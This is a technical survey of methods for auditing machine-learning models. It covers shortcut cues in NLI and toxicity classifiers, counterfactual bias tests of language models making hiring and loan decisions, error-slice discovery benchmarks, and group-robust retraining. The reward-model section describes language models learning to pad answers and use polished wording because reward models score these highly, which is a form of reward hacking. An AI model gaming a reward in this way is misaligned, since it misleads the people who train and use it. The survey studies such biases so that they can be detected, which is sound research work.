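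BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, in which "never" or "always" after a conjunction correlates with the contradiction label. UNMASK confirmed this cue as a shortcut in BERT but not in RoBERTa. No statistic computed from the dataset could have predicted this difference.

The rule with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, but it may well be a shortcut that the test was too small to confirm. Removing its cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words did. The test used only 27 edited texts and, by Ravuru and Srivastava's own estimate, had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They take the failure as evidence that a strong correlation need not become a shortcut, which is true in general, but this rule is a poor example of it.

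#### Sentiment and toxicity

On two sets of film reviews, the best rules were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Five rules on one set and eight on the other had enough examples for the edits, but UNMASK confirmed none of them. Removing the words while keeping the review's sentiment changed BERT's probability by less than one point on average. This shows that the last stage can reject rules with strong correlations, though the result comes from a single training run of one model.

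On online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed all ten rules for both models. Six of the rules list words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, so the models treated the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The largest effect, a fall of about 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so most people would not call them a shortcut. After the edits show that a model uses a cue, a person still has to decide whether it should.

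A full run on MNLI cost $9.54 in fees, including $6.89 for writing the edits. This is much cheaper than the audit of hiring and loan decisions, mainly because running code over the training data costs almost nothing and only ten rules reach the editing stage. The approach requires labelled training data, which outside auditors of commercial language models seldom have.

### Reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores because of their length, the language model learns to pad its answers.

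Some work starts from a fixed list of biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, and states that it is unclear whether its method works for other biases.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read two answers to the same question and suggest a feature that might have led a reward model to score one of them higher. To test the suggestion, a second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Suggestions that pass both tests become training examples for the first model, which learns to make better suggestions about that reward model.

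The trained proposer and the alternatives were compared on 300 new pairs of answers, with three suggestions per pair. For one reward model, 48% of the trained proposer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from an earlier method with a predefined list of attributes. For two other reward models, the best trained proposers reached 41% and 45%, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o. Passing on one pair of answers is fairly weak evidence, because a quarter of suggestions would pass both tests if the edits moved the scores up or down at random.

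He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by one reward model to identify six features that can raise a score without improving the answer. These include padding, polished wording, repeating details from the question and adding precise confidence levels. They then trained the reward model further on examples in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of misleading answers rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the discovered features.

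Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark of better and worse answers in six subsets. In the safety subset, the better answers were much more likely to contain an apology (odds ratio 25.5). In the Focus subset, answers of over 300 words were more likely to be the worse ones (odds ratio 6.39). The paper describes such patterns as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model here, so the results show only correlations in the benchmark. Some of these correlations are also legitimate, because refusing a harmful request is usually the right answer in a safety test.

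### Image classifiers behind an interface

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, deal with image classifiers that return only probabilities. The auditor has no training data and no access to the network's internals. UNBOX searches for words that describe what the classifier associates with a class:

1. An image generator turns a short description into a picture.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the chosen class for that picture.
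3. The program compares this probability with a moving average of earlier ones and also notes how far it is from a high target. It turns both results into a short instruction in words, for example to make a large or a small change.
4. One language model suggests how to improve the description, and another rewrites it in at most 20 words.
5. The loop repeats, and the program keeps the descriptions and words that scored highest.

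If words such as "lake" and "shore" ranked high for a class of waterbirds, an auditor would suspect that the classifier relies on the background. Carnemolla and colleagues used such rankings to audit classifiers of birds and of celebrity faces. They report that the rankings revealed spurious correlations, and that UNBOX was competitive with methods that use the training data or the network's internals.

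Unlike o3 in the audit of hiring and loan decisions, the language models in UNBOX get feedback from the audited model, so they can pursue cues that nobody would have guessed from the task alone. But a high score for a picture of a bird by a lake does not show that the lake contributed to the score. The image generator may also add details that the description does not mention, as the generator in RadEdit linked drains with collapsed lungs. A word from UNBOX is therefore a candidate bias, and the auditor still has to test it by comparing pictures that differ only in that feature.

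### Edits that change more than the target

A counterfactual test depends on the quality of its edits. The quality check that Arcuschin and colleagues used removed 235 of 556 attributes (42%), including 167 of the 257 in hiring. One edit meant to vary the prestige of a school replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. Edits meant to vary the length of a résumé made the short versions 35% shorter than the original by removing achievements and duties. A model that preferred the long versions might have preferred better-documented candidates rather than longer résumés.

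The check does not catch everything. When one of the researchers rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale, the researcher's rating was within one point of the check's 80% of the time, but one point can decide whether a pair passes. In an example the paper gives for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a nice vacation and some great times, while the formal applicant calls the vacation "much-needed" and says it will let the family recharge. The formal version therefore also gives a better reason for the loan.

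The Spanish result has a similar weakness. Some of the edits that added Spanish also added experience, such as translating technical documents. The team compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on 200 résumés to see whether language skill or perceived ethnicity explained the effect. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points. The team concludes that an ethnic or cultural component is the most consistent explanation. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only model in which the pipeline had found the bias.

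Rewriting the edits can also change the size of an effect. With three new sets of edits for one gender attribute, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. An auditor can repeat the test with new edits before reporting a small effect.

UNMASK has to remove a cue without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check 100 accepted edits, and the label was still correct in 94. For natural language inference, it was still correct in 45 of 50, and the other five were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier would lower its probability of contradiction by up to 10 points on average, which is as large as most of the confirmed effects for contradiction rules. RoBERTa's results suggest that the problem is smaller than this in at least one case. Its probability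 hardly changed (p = 0.91) on the same edits for "no" or "none" after "there" or "is", although changed labels should have affected it too.

When several rules apply to the same text, GPT-4o removes all their cues together. The measured drop is therefore the effect of the whole edit, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper limit on what each cue contributes. For toxic comments, they also ran a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, and nine of the ten rules still passed for BERT.

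### The proposer's list

These pipelines replace the auditor's list of attributes with a language model's list, and any attribute missing from that list goes untested. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation is inherent to any automated way of generating hypotheses. Their prompt also steers the model, since it asks for factors that should not affect the decision and gives protected attributes as an example. Unsurprisingly, most of the reported biases concern gender, ethnicity or religion, and only six of the 31 in the table above concern language or tone.

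A language model's list of possible biases can still be better than one from a simple search. On the toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with a ranking of the single words most strongly linked to toxicity. The top ten words were all insults, while UNMASK's ten rules covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had labelled. UNMASK missed "male" and "female", either because GPT-4o never proposed rules for them or because a later filter removed those rules.

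UNMASK can also find no cues. In the RewardBench2 subset for following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the subset has no surface cues or has cues that their rules cannot express. What makes an answer good there probably depends on the instruction, which would be hard to capture with a fixed rule. Their rules also cannot describe a topic or a style, so an empty result does not show that a dataset is free of such cues.

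Language models may also be bad at looking for evidence against their own ideas. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and learns whether they fit. A player who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will be told each time that they fit, even if the rule is "any three rising numbers".

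All eleven models tested, counting a model with and without written reasoning as two, proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Success within 45 turns ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tried more contradicting triples tended to do better. Among the six models that reason in writing before they answer, two prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised average success from 42% to 56%. The other five averaged 19%, and one of the prompts lowered this to 13%.

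Jhaveri and colleagues note that testing cases that fit one's guess is sometimes useful, because it can expose a wrong guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested, achieved the best result, so newer models may do better.

This weakness does little harm where the language model only writes the candidates. In the hiring and loan audit, McNemar's test counts the decisions that go against the hypothesis as well as those that support it, and o3 does not choose which inputs to test. UNBOX is more exposed because its language models choose every new description and try to raise the score. They are instructed to switch to a different scene after three steps without progress, which helps when the search is stuck but not when the score is rising with a picture that contains the wrong cue. RewardExplainer might also narrow its search, since it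 trains the proposer on suggestions like those that have already worked.

An auditor can widen the list by running the proposer several times, using different language models or adding ideas from people who know the field. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0005 to 0.00005, so keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect takes about 30% more pairs per candidate. Most of the added work is editing inputs and collecting decisions for ten times as many candidates.

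## How much discovery methods find and miss

Measuring how many failures a discovery method misses requires a complete list of the failures, which nobody has in a real audit. *HiBug2* (2025) states that error slices have no ground truths and that the field has no standard way to evaluate methods that search for them. Researchers therefore test the methods on data where they already know at least some of the failures.

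Some evaluations use annotated datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the known error slices are the exceptions. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, a common error slice is blond men. But the annotations cover only some of the ways a model can fail, so a method gets no credit for finding a real weakness that nobody annotated, and nobody can tell that weakness from a false alarm. Developers also know the annotated slices when they design a new method.

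Other researchers plant failures, for example by giving a network wrong labels for one kind of image during training. They then know at least one true error slice, but a planted failure may differ from one that arises naturally, and the network may also have natural weaknesses they don't know about. Computer-drawn images remove the problem of unknown weaknesses because the researcher controls everything that varies in them, but they are much simpler than photographs or X-rays.

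### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test that uses computer-drawn images of squares, rectangles, circles and text. A network classifies each image by whether it contains a square. Between six and eight features vary across images, such as an object's colour or the background's texture. Each network has one to three planted error slices, each defined by five to seven features. All training images in those slices are mislabelled. The networks reached about 99% accuracy outside the planted slices and almost 0% inside them, so few errors remained that could form other slices.

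The team scored each method in two steps. A returned group belongs to a true slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. The method has found the slice if the groups that belong to it contain, between them, at least 80% of the slice's images. Then

discovery rate = true slices found / all true slices

false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no true slice / returned groups

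Suppose a true slice has 100 images and a method returns two groups that don't overlap. The first has 50 images, 45 of them from the slice, and the second has 40 images, 38 of them from the slice. Both groups count as part of the slice, and together they contain 83 of its images, so the method has found it. A single group with all 100 slice images and 50 unrelated ones would not count, because only 67% of its images come from the slice.

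Each method could return up to ten groups. The table shows averages over 100 set-ups, along with results on photographs. Barlow uses a decision tree to divide the images.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawn images | False discovery rate, drawn images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
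| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The false discovery rates are lower than an auditor would see, because they exclude groups further down the list than those needed to reach the discovery rate, as well as set-ups where the method found nothing.

The photographs came from COCO, the collection that Johnson and colleagues also used in their human study. Plumb and colleagues trained networks to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and planted one to three error slices in each. The slices ranged from broad ones, such as zebras, to narrower ones, such as elephants with people. The team left out 25 of the 90 set-ups because the network had not learned all the planted failures. They also made the test easier by lowering both 80% thresholds to 50%, but the best method still found fewer than half of the planted slices. The team could not calculate false discovery rates, because a network trained on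 photographs probably has weaknesses besides the planted ones.

PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs may be due to chance, since both rates have a standard error of 0.05. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad error slice, but worse when it had several. Domino did worse than Spotlight on drawn shapes but better on photographs. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to Domino's use of CLIP, which learned from photographs and is probably less suited to drawn shapes.

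The planting method may favour PlaneSpot, which the same team developed. PlaneSpot and Spotlight search the network's embedding, and a network that learns to give wrong answers for one kind of image has to represent that kind internally. A network that fails on a group because it saw too few examples may never have learned to represent the group.

### What makes an error slice hard to find

All four methods found a smaller share of the slices when a network had more of them, often because they merged several true slices into one group. For the slices that PlaneSpot missed, an average of 57% of the images were in merged groups. In eight of the ten set-ups where this was worst, the slices were clearly separate on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the merging came from the clustering rather than the embedding. An auditor who uses PlaneSpot should therefore look at the map as well as the list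 of groups. A merged group can still be useful, since a person may notice that it contains two kinds of image.

Narrower slices were also harder to find. Each additional feature in a slice's definition roughly halves the number of images in it. On the drawn images, every method except Spotlight found fewer of the seven-feature slices than of the five-feature slices. On the photographs, all four methods did worse on the narrower slices.

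All the methods were also less likely to find a slice if its definition included whether the square was above the middle of the image. Which features defined a slice affected Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from other networks, more than PlaneSpot and Spotlight.

The methods' settings made a large difference. Plumb and colleagues tuned one setting per method on 20 separate set-ups where they knew the planted slices:

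| Method | Setting | Values tried | Lowest discovery rate | Highest discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Weight on the model's confidence | 0 to 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Spotlight | Minimum size of a region | 0.5% to 4% of the data | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Domino | Weight on labels and predictions (γ) | 5 to 20 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Barlow | Depth of the decision tree | 3 to 12 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

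An auditor who doesn't know the true slices can't tune a method this way, so the rates on drawn images are probably higher than a real audit would achieve. There may not be a single best setting either. Spotlight had the same discovery rate with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two differed in how well they found broader and narrower slices. Running a method with several settings is safer than relying on one.

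### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a known error slice. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They created the slices in three ways:

- They made a subclass rare, so that it accounted for 1% to 10% of its class (202 settings).
- They introduced a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 between the label and another attribute (706 settings).
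- They gave wrong labels to 1% to 30% of a subclass (327 settings).

The evaluation included only settings where the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice. These failures are milder than SpotCheck's and probably closer to what an auditor would encounter.

Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's top phrase named the slice in 35% to 41% of settings.

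These results are not directly comparable with SpotCheck's discovery rates. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the group that best matched the true slice by its precision over the ten most typical examples. A method can score well even if it finds only a small part of the slice, and the other groups it returns don't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues explain that most studies still use precision because a method may split one true slice into several groups or merge two slices into one, so the share of slices found depends heavily on the rules for matching them.

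A trained model may also have weaknesses other than the known one, and a method that finds those instead will get a low score. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests with simulated predictions. For photographs, the simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, with errors random within each group so that it had no other weakness to find. With its usual embeddings, Domino's precision over ten examples averaged 0.57 on photographs, 0.77 on chest X-rays and 0.70 on brain recordings. Over 40% of the examples it selected for photographs therefore still came from outside the slice.

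### Text classifiers

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (2023) introduced a benchmark for text called DEIM and a method called Edisa, which resembles Domino. One of its tests doesn't need known slices. Hua, Jin and colleagues fitted each method on labelled texts, used the resulting error slices to predict which new texts a classifier would get wrong, and checked the predictions against the true labels. The table shows the share of these predicted errors that were real, averaged over nine datasets, for classifiers built on three language models.

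| How the texts were selected | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| Domino | 51% | 47% | 38% |
| Classifier's lowest confidence | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| At random | 31% | 32% | 18% |

Domino did no better than picking the texts on which the classifier was least confident. Hua and colleagues tuned both methods on only one of the nine datasets, which may have worsened Domino's results more, since they found Domino harder to tune. The test shows that the error slices carry over to new texts, but not whether the texts in a slice share anything a person could name.

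To test that, the team listed 38 features, including negation, sentence length and mentions of a religion. They took misclassified texts that shared one feature (the target texts), mixed them with randomly chosen texts, and measured how many of the target texts each method placed in an error slice. On average, Edisa placed 59% of the target texts in an error slice, and Domino 54%. Edisa's results ranged from 12% on one set of film reviews to 95% or more on three other datasets.

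Average precision was only 19% for both methods. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's description implies that about half the texts in each mixture were targets, in which case picking texts at random would give a precision of about 50%.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Domino's benchmark. The paper's own method, MCSD, links each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then looks for a set of examples with high loss and many links to one another. The table gives precision over ten examples.

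| Method | Correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot, which had the highest discovery rate in SpotCheck, came last here. It did best on slices with wrong labels and worst on rare subclasses, so SpotCheck's use of wrong labels may have helped it there. The difference in scoring may also explain part of the change in rank. Coming first in one benchmark is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to choose a method.

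MCSD also did better than Domino on average precision, a stricter measure that depends on how highly a method ranks all members of the slice. MCSD scored 38% to 52%, and Domino scored 30% to 38%.

Konforti and colleagues tested older methods on ordinary image classifiers and on the concept-based models that CB-SLICE needs. They measured precision over ten examples and the share of the whole matching group that came from the true slice, and the table gives the figures in that order.

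| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.10 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.11 |
| Sums of digits | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

On Waterbirds, about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's groups were from the true slice, but only 5% of all the images in those groups were. Someone might recognise the problem from the ten images, but if they used the whole group to measure the model's accuracy or retrain it, most of the images would be from outside the true slice.

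The newest methods seem to find known slices more accurately than Domino, by about 10 points on Domino's benchmark. But each comparison comes from a team presenting a new method, and neither Yu et al. nor Konforti et al. measured a false discovery rate. CB-SLICE also needs suitable concept labels. There is still no good evidence that any method finds most of the unknown weaknesses in an ordinary model.

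### What an empty result means

Discovery methods nearly always return some groups, so an empty result usually means that none of the groups held up when the auditor checked them. How reassuring this is depends on the discovery rate. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain error slice, and let d be the probability that the search would find it. If the check lets through no false alarms, then

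probability that the slice exists after an empty result = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 50%. An empty result from PlaneSpot lowers the probability to 11% on drawn images, where its discovery rate is 0.88, but only to 34% on photographs, where its rate is 0.48. An empty result from Barlow, with a rate of 0.09, lowers it only to 48%.

The later check can also miss a real slice. If the search returns 48% of real slices and the check confirms 80% of those, the two steps together find about 38%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend using them alongside standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

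Searching the same data again with a different embedding can reveal other groups. Bissoto and colleagues searched the same chest X-rays using general-purpose CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text. The accuracy gaps were similar, but four of the 15 groups found with BiomedCLIP had a clear link to lung disease, compared with none of the 15 found with CLIP. Only the CLIP search found a group linked to high body weight.

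### Planting a failure in one's own data

Published discovery rates may not apply to an auditor's own model and data. To estimate what a search would miss there, the auditor can plant failures and see how many the search finds:

1. Choose a recorded attribute that defines a slice about as large as the failures of concern, such as side-view X-rays.
2. Make a copy of the model or its predictions fail more often on that slice.
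3. Confirm on test data that accuracy has dropped by the intended amount.
4. Hide the attribute and run the usual search, with the same settings and the same number of groups to inspect. The person who describes the groups must not know what the planted failure is.
5. Repeat with other attributes, slice sizes and accuracy gaps, and record the share found for each size and gap.

The easiest way to plant a failure is to change the recorded predictions. If a model is right on 90% of 300 side-view films, changing 90 randomly chosen correct predictions to wrong ones lowers its accuracy to 60%. This works well for testing methods like Domino that need only predictions and an outside embedding, but it is a poor test of methods that search the model's own embedding, because the model has not learned the failure.

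For those methods, the auditor has to train a copy of the model with wrong labels on the slice. Plumb and colleagues tried milder approaches on 50 set-ups with drawn images. Mislabelling half of a slice's images produced all the intended failures in 36 set-ups, and mislabelling 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, because the networks still recognised the squares. Step 3 is therefore essential, because without it the auditor may conclude that the search missed a failure that the model never had.

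Planting only a few slices gives a rough estimate of the discovery rate. If the search finds 9 of 20 planted slices, the estimated rate is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%. The auditor can use some planted slices to choose the method's settings but should estimate the rate on others, because reusing the same ones will make the estimate too high.

Repantis and colleagues confirmed no error patterns in a language model's answers to questions from two public benchmarks, and they used simulations to interpret this result. In simulated audits of the same size, their procedure confirmed even a true gap of 15 points in at most 10% of runs, so they conclude that their audits can't rule out real differences of this size.

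The planted failures should be as subtle as the ones the auditor is worried about. The search by Bissoto and colleagues separated all four combinations of their two planted artifacts, but they had deliberately made the artifacts' effects strong. Planted slices also have to use a recorded attribute, and embeddings may represent such attributes better than ones nobody has thought of. The share of planted failures that a search finds is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of unknown failures it would find.

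## How to combine the methods, and what that costs

Each method misses some kinds of failure, so an auditor has to use several. A workable order is:

1. Score the model on the predefined slices.
2. Search part of the data for further error slices and cues.
3. Check each candidate on examples that played no part in the search.
4. Label the confirmed attributes throughout the test set and add them to the predefined slices.
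5. Repair the model if necessary, and start again whenever the model or the data change.

The predefined slices come first because they take little effort to score once the labels exist, and a gap on one of them may explain several groups that a search returns later. For steps 2 and 3, Yu and colleagues describe the usual research practice of finding slices in the validation data and scoring them on the test data. An auditor can split the data the same way, but should choose the test examples using the written description of the slice rather than the algorithm's grouping.

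Chest drains have been through this cycle. After the error audit of 2019 uncovered the slice, later studies scored other networks on it directly.

### Choosing a search

The choice depends mainly on whether the model makes errors on the available data and on how much access the auditor has.

| What the auditor has | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and the model's predictions | Domino with CLIP or a medical equivalent | Domino with BERT or a similar embedding |
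| Errors and the model's embeddings | PlaneSpot or Spotlight | Spotlight |
| Errors, the model's internals and its training data | InfEmbed | InfEmbed |
| Few or no errors, but internals or training data | SpRAy on heatmaps (needs internals) | UNMASK or a sparse autoencoder (need training data) |
| Few or no errors, and only the model's outputs | UNBOX, followed by edited images | Biases proposed by a language model, tested with counterfactual pairs |

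Reading through the model's errors, if there are any, takes little effort and should come before any of these methods. SliceLine or Slice Finder can search the recorded columns in tables of data. For single objects within an image, GH-ESD is a better fit than clustering whole images.

A search for error slices can find only what the evaluation data contain. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, warn that statistics may not reveal a failure that is rare in those data, and they call for closer cooperation between automated search and human reasoning. Image generators are a partial exception because an auditor can write any prompt. *FailureAtlas* (2025) varies the prompt one attribute at a time, but there are a vast number of possible prompts and each image is slow to generate.

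### What labelling costs

The fees for language models in the pipelines described earlier ranged from about ten dollars to a few thousand. Human time can easily cost more. If an auditor inspects random examples, then

inspections needed = examples wanted / slice's share of the data

Finding 100 examples of a slice that makes up 2% of the data takes 5,000 inspections on average, or about 14 hours at ten seconds each. Because the yield varies by chance, an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 100 examples needs about 5,900 inspections. But the same images can be used for several slices. If the annotator answers ten questions about each image, one per slice, 5,000 images provide about 100 examples of each of ten slices of that size.

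With text retrieval, the annotator has fewer images to inspect, only those that best match a description. But these tend to be the easy ones, as the broccoli pictures in the study by Johnson and colleagues showed.

Suppose a collection of 100,000 images contains 2,000 members of a slice, divided as follows:

| Part of the ranking | Images | Slice members | Inspections per member found | Model's accuracy on members |
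|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches | 4,000 | 1,200 | 3.3 | 90% |
| Everything else | 96,000 | 800 | 120 | 60% |

An auditor who inspects random images among the best matches finds 100 members after about 330 inspections and measures an accuracy of 90% on them. The true accuracy is 78%, because the best matches contain only 60% of the members and accuracy on the other 40% is 60%. To correct the estimate, the auditor can also inspect 1,200 random images from the rest of the collection, which yields about ten more members, and weight the two accuracies by the estimated number of members in each part. The corrected estimate has an interval of about ±13 points after about 1,530 inspections, compared with about ±15 points from inspecting 1,530 random images from the whole collection.

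In this case, retrieval therefore saves a lot of work in gathering examples but very little in measuring accuracy. It works well for exploring a candidate or collecting extra training data. An auditor needs at least some random inspections to produce a figure for a published audit.

### Active slice discovery

Another way to reduce labelling is to let a classifier choose which examples to label. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) propose that an annotator first mark a few examples as inside or outside a slice. A small classifier trains on these labels and selects an example whose membership it predicts with the least confidence. The annotator labels that example, and the classifier retrains. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

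They tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity. The classifier received either embeddings from Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, or features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that model. Slices that depend on recognisable words, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Slices based on readers' reactions were harder, and the classifier's accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

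On the "disagree" slice, the best classifier was a neural network that reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, about 2% of the 12,504 available, but its settings needed careful tuning. A simpler linear classifier on the autoencoder's features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, or 8%. Choosing uncertain examples to label worked better than choosing at random or for variety. The team found that 2% to 10% of the labels were enough for competitive accuracy on several slices.

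These results cover only part of an auditor's problem, because the slices were already defined and the dataset's existing labels took the place of an annotator. In a real search, the annotator would have to decide what the first few errors have in common, and might change the definition along the way. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high for a small slice. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. And because the method selects borderline cases for labelling, the labelled examples are not a representative sample for measuring how the audited model performs on the slice.

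### Retesting after a change

Once the labels exist, rescoring every slice after an update takes little effort for an ordinary classifier. It takes more effort for a system in which a language model works through a long task. *CASPER*, a method by Muse, Briand and colleagues, chooses which groups of tests to rerun first. They tested it on a program that repairs software, using the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

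CASPER groups tasks by how the program behaved on them before the change. It describes this behaviour with ten measurements from the program's logs, including the share of steps spent on testing and how concentrated the edits were in one file. It then uses an evolutionary search to look for groups of 5 to 19 tasks with similar measurements and mostly the same outcome (success or failure). The tasks in a group need not share anything a person could name, so these groups are not slices in the usual sense.

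After a change, the tester reruns one to four tasks from each group. CASPER uses the results to predict which groups got worse and puts those groups at the top of the list. With 52 groups, the tester runs 52 to 208 of the 500 tasks.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model from another family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
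| First new prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second new prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four changes, the average improved while some groups got worse. But a group counts as worse after just one additional failure, and CASPER deliberately builds groups in which nearly every task had the same outcome. A group with no failures can only stay the same or get worse. So some groups would probably "get worse" even if the tester reran the program unchanged, and such a rerun would be a useful control.

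Muse and colleagues measured the ranking by plotting the share of worsened groups found against the share of groups inspected. The area under this curve was 8% to 49% larger with CASPER than with a random order, and the advantage generally grew with the number of tasks rerun. These figures come from the best of 12 versions of the method for each change. For the new model from the same family, the worst version with three tasks per group did worse than a random order (0.37 against 0.41), so a tester who must choose a version in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

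### Repair without naming the groups

Once the audit has confirmed a slice, a developer can collect more examples of it or give its examples more weight in training. Some methods infer the weak groups from a first model's errors, so nobody has to name them. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model briefly and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model in which each of these examples counts several times. The idea is that a briefly trained model learns the easy cue first and fails where that cue is misleading.

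The list of errors can be useful even if most of its examples come from outside the worst group. On the Waterbirds pictures, the list included 87.5% of the examples from the worst group, waterbirds on land. These made up 19% of the list, compared with about 1% of the training data. Replacing every example on the list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters, not the particular pictures.

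The table compares worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, Just Train Twice (JTT) and group DRO. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | JTT tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 62.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 40.6% |
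| Natural language inference | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | – |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | – |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But in the first three columns, settings such as how long to train the first model were chosen using group labels on the validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) suggests one way this can happen. The first model may fit its training data so closely that it makes too few errors to reveal the weak groups.

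Tuning needs few labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation examples, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. The harder requirement is knowing in advance which attribute to label. Step 4 of the audit meets it, since the newly labelled slices can also guide the repair.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, explain why average accuracy is a poor guide. The validation data usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well on both. They define a "price of unawareness":

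price = best worst-group accuracy among the settings tried / worst-group accuracy with the settings chosen by average accuracy

For JTT on Waterbirds, the chosen settings gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, no better than ordinary training in the same experiment. Other settings reached about 60%, roughly 1.36 times as high.

TAB has no extra settings to choose. It records the loss on each training example throughout training, splits each class into two clusters by these histories, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. TAB's worst-group accuracy was 55.9% on Waterbirds, but only 40.0% on celebrity faces, where group DRO reached 85.7%. A single TAB run took up to two and a half times as long as ordinary training. In one comparison, JTT took almost 15 times as long as TAB, including the search for good settings.

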